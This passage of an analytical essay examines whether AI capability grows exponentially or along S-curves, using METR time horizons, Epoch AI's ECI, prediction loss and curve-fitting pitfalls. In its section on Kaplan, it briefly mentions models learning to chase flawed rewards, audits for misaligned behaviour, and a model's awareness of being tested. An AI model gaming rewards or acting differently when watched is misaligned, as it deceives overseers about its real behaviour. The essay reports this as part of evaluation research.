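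Squared error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at 2 hours 17 minutes, adds more than a thousand times as much squared error as a 10% miss on GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, but Ge and colleagues scored it in minutes, which gave their S-curve the same unfair advantage that the hyperbolic fit from the online forum had.

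The S-curve fits older models poorly, but its score barely reflects this. A curve with its midpoint in June 2025 and a ceiling of 206 minutes needs an r of roughly 0.25 to 0.3 per month to pass near GPT-5 and near Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour. Extended back to March 2023, that curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of under half a minute, at least eight times too short. This error adds only about 1 to the score of 27. If errors were measured as ratios, the natural choice for a question about growth rates, it would count heavily against the S-curve.

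Ge and colleagues concede that the two fits minimise different things and that the comparison is unfair, but they still use the errors to rank versions of their two-part model. The error is 204 with logistic curves for both parts, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials, and they conclude that S-shaped growth looks more plausible within their framework. But the exponential version reduces to METR's plain exponential when m is zero, so if it were fitted to minimise squared minutes, its error could not exceed the plain exponential's 340. Its error was eight times as high because Ge and colleagues fitted it to pass-or-fail results on individual tasks. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting procedure as well as the shape of growth.

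All these errors also come from the same 15 models used to fit the curves. As the paper says, the real test is which curve predicts later models.

### The forecast against the models of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 only days after the last model in the paper's data. METR published its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, and the estimate was already above the S-curve's ceiling. Later models had much longer horizons.

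| Model | Task suite | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | old | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | new | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | new | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h |

The first row alone would not rule out a ceiling of 3 hours 26 minutes, because its interval extends well below that. The task results behind it were also strange. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the model succeeded on a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks but about half of the four- to sixteen-hour tasks.

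The later rows can't be compared directly with the ceiling, because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to horizons from the old suite. Raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), brings it to only 5 hours 19 minutes. That is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6 and more than three hours below the lower bound for Mythos Preview.

Errors in the human completion times cannot justify the ceiling either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor also multiplies the fitted ceiling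 by that factor. The only bias the reanalysis could not test is whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and so understate recent growth.

The single S-curve has therefore failed, and the paper's looser suggestion that growth might be linear did little better. A straight line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 through GPT-5's 137 minutes in August gives about four hours for March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from the same starting point gives about 3.6 hours for that month.

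The two-part model has the same error because, as Ge and colleagues report, its forecast stays close to METR's line until about July 2026. It predicts a plateau only after that. Testing that prediction requires other measures, because METR's task suite gives no reliable time horizons above 16 hours.

Most of them show no plateau. METR's estimate that the pace nearly doubled is based on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, after the supposed inflection of reasoning. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. OpenAI's results are more mixed. Agents' success on research tasks rose steeply during 2026 but varied from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

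In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that AI is improving at it more slowly. He finds that the time horizon at 80% reliability on OpenAI's own tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is the best recent evidence for the sceptics' view, but four months of slower growth on messy tasks fits a slower exponential as well as it fits an approaching ceiling.

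OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is a separate check on base ability. Ge and colleagues argue that base models stopped improving because further scaling cost too much. The long plateau in the loss supports this for the years up to 2025, but the loss then fell steeply in 2026. The fitted curve wrongly implied that base ability was approaching a permanent ceiling, when its improvement had only paused.

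### Whether another S-curve arrives

Advocates of continued growth reply that a trend built from S-curves lasts as long as new ones keep coming. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* presents the University of Pennsylvania forecast as a prime example of calling the end of a trend too early, since the next model released after the analysis was far above the predicted curve. The post accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that people tend to assume the end has come just when they happen to be looking.

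The same post gives an example of the stacking stopping. Record airspeeds rose through three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets, and each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last, the ramjet, topped out at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and growth ended there because nobody had enough economic reason to build a successor.

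Ge and colleagues' main point is that extending an exponential tacitly assumes another breakthrough, which isn't guaranteed even though breakthroughs have been common in AI for a decade. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, adds that a stack of S-curves must itself become an S-curve unless the supply of new ones is inexhaustible. He grants that stacking could imitate an exponential for longer than humanity lasts, so his argument rules out endless growth but has no bearing on the next five years.

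Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for people who cannot model a trend's causes. Under this rule, a trend should last about as long again as it has lasted so far, so if it is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next n years is n / (a + n). Counting seven years from 2019, the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But the post says to count from the last change of shape, and Epoch AI dates an acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Counted from then, the current trend is a little over two years old in December 2026, and the chance of a change within two more years is nearly one half. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, which could be a further acceleration.

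*METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown because the share of computing power that companies give to reinforcement learning can't rise indefinitely. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can multiply that share fiftyfold by moving half its computing power over. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total. Growth would then return to a slower exponential rather than reach a ceiling. The published measures for 2026 do not yet show such a slowdown. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic, the only company it investigated.

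The larger the gain from each S-curve, the less often a new one has to arrive to sustain exponential growth. At a growth rate g, a technology that multiplies the horizon by M must have a successor within ln M / g years. METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 is a growth rate of 1.93 per year, so a tenfold gain sustains the trend for 14 months and a hundredfold gain for about two years and five months. Continuing the exponential therefore requires another advance on the scale of reasoning every year or two, or a steady stream of smaller ones. If AI is now speeding up the research, as METR believes, such advances may also come more often than they did in the past.

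The hypothesis that AI capability follows a stack of S-curves is hard to refute if its supporters can add a curve after every surprise. They could attribute the jump at Mythos Preview to a third technology, for example, and postpone the predicted plateau by another two years. The hypothesis becomes testable only if people name the components in advance and measure each one separately, as OpenAI's loss figures now allow for pretraining. Ge and colleagues wanted to divide reasoning and base ability further, into data, training methods and model design, but found that outsiders know too little about the leading models to do so.

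## Whether AI capability can be measured on a scale with equal units

Ge and colleagues and their critics fit different curves to the same numbers, and both treat those curves as describing capability. This is valid only if equal increases in the numbers represent equal increases in capability. In August 2026 a contributor to an online forum argued that no existing measure of AI meets this condition. If the argument is right, nobody can say whether capability itself grows exponentially, though people can still ask how a particular measurement grows.

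### What a growth claim requires of a scale

Money is measured on a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which has equal units but no true zero. Going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same rise as going from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as finishing places in a race do, so changing the numbers loses no information as long as their order stays the same.

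Testing for exponential growth in the strict sense requires a ratio scale, because the growth rate is the gain divided by the level. The series 100, 200, 400 doubles in every period. Adding 1,000 to each number changes the growth rates to 9% and then 17%. An interval scale still allows a weaker test, because the gains are 100 and then 200 in both versions. It can show that the gains double, but not the proportion by which the quantity itself grows.

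An ordinal scale does not determine even the shape of the curve. The table gives three sets of scores for the same five imaginary models, released one per year.

| Year | x | 2^x | 100 × 2^x / (100 + 2^x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 91.1 |

The scores under x rise in a straight line, those under 2^x rise exponentially, and those in the last column follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. All three columns rank the models identically. The formula K × h / (K + h) turns any exponential series h into a logistic curve with ceiling K. If a measure can only rank models, whether their progress looks exponential or S-shaped depends on the choice of scale.

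### Benchmark scores and Elo ratings

A benchmark score is on a ratio scale when it is read as a count of correct answers, so 20% is twice 10%. But one essayist points out that a given gain in score can mean almost any gain in skill. An autopilot that gives the right control input 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. By contrast, a system that makes scientific breakthroughs is valuable even if it succeeds only a few times in a hundred. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so they level off near the top whether or not progress in skill is slowing.

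Elo ratings, which come from chess, come closer to a scale with equal units. An Elo rating R corresponds to a playing strength S through R = 400 × log₁₀ S, and the odds that player A beats player B are S_A to S_B. Strength has a true zero, at which a player always loses. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent and adds about 120 Elo points, so a player who gains 120 points a year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength.

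A strength scale based on the odds of winning has equal units for winning, which in a game is nearly the same thing as ability. But most work has no opponent. If one model outscores another on a coding test 999 times in 1,000, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, yet few people would call it 1,000 times better at coding. The scale has problems even in chess. People never beat the best programs because people eventually make a clear mistake, so the scale rates the programs as infinitely better than any person.

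### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one index, the ECI, with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

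The slope, or discrimination, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes no assumption about how capability changes over time or with computing power, so any trend in the index comes from the scores.

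The zero and the unit of the ECI are conventions. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150. The scale could still have equal intervals, but the essayist argues that these are conventional too, because they depend on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, the step from 95% to 99.9% is 1.35 times as large as the step from 50% to 95%. With the cumulative form of the bell curve, which statisticians also use for tests, it is only 0.88 times as large. The essayist considers this a minor problem, since the ranking of models by ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the ECI itself and a different curve would hardly change the overall picture.

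The larger problem is that people design benchmarks around current models. A test that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them, so designers write questions that today's best models get partly right. If progress were slowing while each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, small gains in capability would produce large gains in score, and the two effects could cancel, leaving a steady upward line. The statistical method can separate these effects only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope. Real benchmarks fit that shape to varying degrees.

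There is also little data for such a demanding task. The index uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks. By comparison, a test for people may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers.

### The same progress on two axes

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models of September 2024. METR's time horizon has meanwhile curved upwards, but it too rises in a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI puts the ECI's pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly 5.4 points. Equal gains on the ECI therefore correspond to ever larger gains, in hours, on METR's measure.

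METR's own data contain the same pair of curves. The essayist plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completes, and it rises in nearly straight lines, with a steeper one after 2024. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. This happens because METR's regression is an item response model in which a model's total score nearly determines its ability, and its horizon is the exponential of that ability.

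The exponential may therefore come from how human task times vary with difficulty rather than from how AI improves. In psychologists' data, the time a person needs for a task tends to rise exponentially with its difficulty, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. If AI models improve at a steady pace in terms of difficulty, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human hours, will grow exponentially.

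The horizon gives odd results if it is treated as a linear measure of capability. The essayist puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, slightly below METR's January estimate, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. On a linear scale, this routine update to one product added more capability than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the same problem appears without it, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The essayist allows that intuition could be wrong, since people also hear loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. The figures alone don't show whether the linear measure or the intuition is wrong.

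### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

METR's regression makes a further assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped it and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall. The formula becomes

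ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a differs from model to model, and b and f are the same for all. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's assumption amounts to making f a straight line.

The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 3. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to go from 3 minutes to 30 but a much larger one to go from 30 to 300, so equal distances on METR's log chart do not represent equal improvements in ability.

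Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just fitting noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. On average, both versions of their model beat the straight-line baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AI models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AI models, so the correction barely changes the recent doubling times.

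Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but one of their results affects how to interpret it. Their model estimates each AI model's ability without converting it into minutes. They raised 2 to the power of these abilities, using the zero and unit that fit best, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a chart of ability with labels in minutes. If so, ability has risen roughly in a straight line, and one unit of it means a fixed change in the odds of success on any task in the suite. That is an interval scale, though only for METR's software tasks.

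The relationship might also change beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take people up to 30 hours, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies from other fields in which human time poorly predicted AI success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically useful work.

### Replies to the argument

Human time is at least a unit that people understand, and employers pay for work by the hour. Second Thoughts notes that it also let METR compare very different sets of tasks. The essayist objects that a task's length depends on who does it, and that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks drawn from METR's code. But if experts are faster by the same factor on every task, using their times shortens all the horizons by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The objection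 affects growth rates only if the experts' advantage differs between short and long tasks.

Time horizons are harder to translate into usefulness. While the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers estimated AI's effect on their speed at between a 20% loss and a 20% gain, with many caveats. The fivefold rise clearly did not make engineers five times as productive, at least in that setting.

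Defenders also note that different measures sped up at about the same time, as Epoch AI found for the ECI and the time horizon in 2024. The essayist thinks both measures could have the same fault. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived in 2024, just as companies began to train reasoning models. Benchmarks since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the same gain in ability would raise scores more. METR's suite has a similar break between its easiest quarter, which is mostly single-step tasks, and the rest. Models began to gain faster once they had passed that quarter.

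One oddity in METR's data supports the essayist. Crediting Opus 4.6 with all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. A single curve has to fit the short and long tasks together, and perfect results on the short ones make it steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. The essayist calls the case for a shared fault far from conclusive. Even so, the possibility of one makes the agreement between the two measures weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

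Prediction loss can be used to check capability trends without relying on benchmark designers, but the results are mixed. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in 2024, so it does not confirm that year's acceleration. In 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses fell much faster. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November, or about 0.043 a year, though the November figure is for an unreleased model. The same report notes that METR found no speed-up in the ECI as large as the one in OpenAI's loss. Both measures show faster progress in 2026, but by different amounts.

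### The expenditure horizon

A measure in dollars would have equal units and a true zero. METR used dollars for its expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent improve something by the same amount. The measure is based on the size of the improvement rather than a pass or fail result, and it includes the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most of METR's trial runs.

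The dollar figures depend on the assumed cost of a person's work, however. METR asked two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun about six of their improvements, and they recalled spending about 140 hours on them, for a combined gain of 9.8%. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the earlier research that some of the ideas came from. The table gives the horizons of two models under three assumed costs.

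| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR concludes that the models' ranking roughly holds but the amounts change greatly. At the lowest cost the ranking reverses, although a $40 difference may be noise. Opus 4.8's horizon is 1.4 times GPT-5.5's at $2,500 but three quarters of it at $1,000, so "twice as capable" would not have a stable meaning here either.

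The trial also cannot provide a growth rate. It covers six models on one problem, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 have a horizon of zero, from which proportional growth is impossible. The measure also stops working once agents outperform people at every budget, because the two cost curves then never cross and the horizon is infinite by definition. The same happens to the time horizon of a model that is always at least as reliable as experts.

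### Prediction loss as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies adopt prediction loss as a shared measure of general intelligence. He also wants them to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He argues that loss has stayed useful for longer than benchmarks have. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests used in GPT-2's day, but researchers still tracked loss, and each large drop in it brought new abilities. OpenAI's model at a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

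Loss resembles a physical quantity in having a true zero, which is perfect prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next word-piece a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. No one could have inferred from those percentages that the difference separated a fluent chatbot from a model that solves open problems in mathematics. thezvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

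Pachocki points out that nobody knows the floor of the loss, the lowest value it can reach. Between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.76, a drop of 16% measured from zero. If the floor is 0.5, the gap above it shrank by 37%, and if the floor is 0.65, it shrank by 58%. The growth rate of progress therefore depends on the floor, which OpenAI does not know. Near the floor, Pachocki writes, smaller drops in loss would mean larger leaps in intelligence.

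Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet 凤凰网 reports that they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. A cap on loss would also have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scores higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

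Companies could also easily game a limit on loss. They could make a model's loss look worse without making the finished product worse, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining, and customers do not pay for low loss. To make a model look weak on the ECI, companies would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it.

Kaplan also argues that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a flawed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He reports that Anthropic's automated audits found less misaligned behaviour in its larger recent models. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. He calls this finding preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested.

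Anthropic's figures show that loss and the index are only loosely connected, even within one family of models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011 and the score rose by 4.8 points. If both measures had equal units of capability, a drop in loss about five times as large would have raised the score by about five times as much.

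Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own word-pieces. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. Companies can solve this problem in practice by cooperating. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same word-pieces and obtained 0.819, which thezvi reports as directly comparable with OpenAI's figures.

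Kaplan wants companies to track loss together with the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Adding the ECI makes the capability scale depend on benchmark design again, but it captures the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses.

### What a ranking can still show

Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Calendar time has equal units, so one model's lead over another in months is meaningful even if the difference in their scores is not. Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its index, while its best public model in early December, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. On any such scale, Anthropic was therefore at least two months ahead of its own public products.

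A complete halt would also appear on every scale, because new models would stop outranking old ones. That has not happened, so progress has not stopped, whichever scale is used. But whether progress is slowing depends on the size of the steps between models, which a ranking leaves out.

The essayist thinks people can also rank some gaps by size, just as they can see that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Few would doubt that the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Such judgments can support broad comparisons, but they are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

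Growth rates remain meaningful for quantities that have their own units. For example, the length of the software tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long humans take to do them, either has or has not doubled every few months, whatever that implies about capability in general. The essayist regards economic measures as the least bad single summary of AI's progress, because the price people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

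## Whether a short series can tell one curve from another

A short series often cannot show whether a quantity is following an exponential or an S-curve, because the two differ little early on and measurement error hides the difference. This is true even for quantities with equal units and a true zero, such as dollars and hours.

### A logistic series that looks exponential

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve, doubles every 4 months while it is small, and has reached a tenth of its ceiling at the latest observation. The table compares this curve with the exponential that has the same early growth, giving both as percentages of the logistic curve's ceiling.

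| Months after the last observation | Logistic series | Matching exponential | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 31 | 44 | 1.4 |
| 12.7 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 24.7 | 89 | 800 | 9.0 |

At the last observation, the exponential is 11% above the logistic series. About 13 months later it is twice as high, and a year after that it is nine times as high.

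If x stands for e^(r(t − t₀)) and K is the ceiling, the exponential is K × x and the logistic series is K × x / (1 + x). The logistic series therefore falls short of the exponential by the fraction x / (1 + x), which is also the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is a tenth below the exponential, whatever the doubling time.

In practice an analyst doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the observations. With seven error-free observations of this series, taken 4 months apart and ending at a tenth of the ceiling, a straight line fitted to the logarithms comes within 3% of each one. Its R² is 0.9999, and it gives a doubling time of 4.1 months. Extended by 25 months, the line gives more than seven times the true value.

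Real capability measurements have much larger errors than 10%. Of the new time horizons METR (2026) published in January 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 was the most precise relative to its size, at 121 minutes with a 95% interval of 74 to 201. Its lower limit is 39% below the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the lower limit is 47% below the estimate and the upper limit is 2.3 times the estimate. The ECI has narrower intervals, but they are still too wide to detect a 10% shortfall in the time horizon. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5.4 ECI points, so a 10% shortfall would be about 0.8 points. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, so the lower limit is 2.5 points below the score.

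Many observations together can reveal a shortfall that a single observation can't, because their random errors partly cancel. Errors shared by all the models, such as a wrong estimate of how long people take to do a long task, do not cancel. Company accounts are more exact, but a series such as Anthropic's quarterly revenue has few points.

### Why early data say little about the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem with a general equation for S-curves:

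dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

Here k is the early growth rate and H is a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y rises to the ceiling K. For the logistic curve, H = 1 − y/K. While y is small, H is close to 1, so the data determine k well but contain almost no information about K. After the inflection point, new data determine the ceiling but not the early growth rate.

The logistic curve is a favourable case for estimating a ceiling, because its proportional growth rate falls from the beginning. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a curve whose proportional growth rate does not fall until the series reaches half its ceiling. Growth is exactly exponential up to that point, so even unlimited error-free observations before it could not reveal the ceiling. No theory of AI progress determines how growth would slow, so a forecaster who fits a logistic curve is assuming part of the answer.

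Forecasts from such fits also tend to be too low, because the fitted inflection point usually falls near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, contains the same warning, that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. Ge and colleagues' logistic fit to METR's horizons matches this pattern, with an inflection point five months before the last model in the data.

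Oil production is a well-known example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world output would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, while production kept rising. In July 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a peer-reviewed paper forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

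Knowing the growth rate in advance can improve an estimate of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy observations from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, then repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. These averages probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range whose average is already 1. They recommend treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that whatever slows growth acts strongly from the start.

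### Common errors in fitting growth curves

A high R² is weak evidence for any particular curve, because most of the variation in a rising series is the rise itself. If a series grows linearly from 100 to 1,000, gaining 75 every month, a straight line fitted to its logarithms still has an R² of 0.91. The pattern of the errors is more informative. In the logistic example above, the R² is 0.9999, but the observations lie below the fitted line at both ends and above it in the middle, which is how a slowing series looks on a log chart.

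Analysts also tend to overcount their evidence, because the points in a series are rarely independent. METR runs each model several times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so eight runs of one task provide much less evidence than eight independent observations. METR's new and old task suites also overlap heavily, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Successive models from one company share data and methods, and a company that releases one unusually strong model often releases another soon after.

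The start date can determine the result. METR's time horizon would grow 13-fold over the next two years at its doubling time since 2019 (196 days), and about 300-fold at its doubling time since 2024 (89 days). The title claim of *METR Time Horizons*, tenfold growth a year, depends on a late start. A late start is legitimate if there is a reason for it outside the series, such as a new training method. If the analyst chose it because the line bends there, the usual error bars are too narrow, since they don't account for the search for the bend.

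Fitting in raw units overweights the newest values, as it did in the hyperbolic fit to METR's data and the comparison by Ge and colleagues. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted COVID-19 cases in logarithms for this reason. However, taking logarithms changes what a curve is called. A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon is an exponential in hours, and an exponential in the logarithm is a double exponential in hours, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Readers can't interpret "linear" or "exponential" unless the analyst states the unit.

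Many charts of AI progress include only models that set a record when they came out. This is reasonable for tracking the best available model, but it favors models whose scores are too high by chance. If a tester measured five equally able models, each with a random error as large as METR's interval implies for o3, the highest score would be about a third too high on average. The real bias is smaller because the models share many of METR's errors, but it can grow as companies release more models, which would make the trend look steeper than it is.

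### Epoch AI's test on held-out data

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison of curves that avoids most of these errors. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives a model five attempts and no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a line with at most one break. The other five bend upwards: a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

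The test imitated real forecasting. For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict every later model. It then repeatedly added one observation, refitted the curves and predicted again until the data ran out. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors on models released within six months of the end of the fitted data. Forecasts for the other three measures started later because there were fewer early models.

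Epoch AI also ran the test on record-setting models only, on all the main numbered releases of three companies, and on two daily versions of the record. The daily versions keep a cluster of releases from looking like faster progress. It then removed single observations, or a tenth of the days, to see whether the winning curve changed. It counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

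Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and the pair of lines fitted them best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These findings held for all four ways of choosing the data. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that companies' recent training has not focused on work under such tight limits. It also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

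The study is strong evidence against a single constant rate since 2023, at least in programming and mathematics, but it provides much less evidence about what comes next. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study could not have found an S-curve. The winning pair of lines also fits the past better than it could have predicted it, because nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first one came out in September 2024.

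Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new Bayesian method for computing the ECI, dated 4 November 2026, and the April results apply to the earlier version of the ECI.

### The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

Two months before Epoch AI's study, Moss (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Moss refitted METR's data with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it as data come in.

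METR estimates the horizons first and then fits a trend line, but Moss did both at once with item response theory. In Moss's model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, though tasks of equal length may differ in difficulty. Moss tried four curves for ability over release dates: linear, quadratic, power law and saturating, which levels off at a ceiling. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

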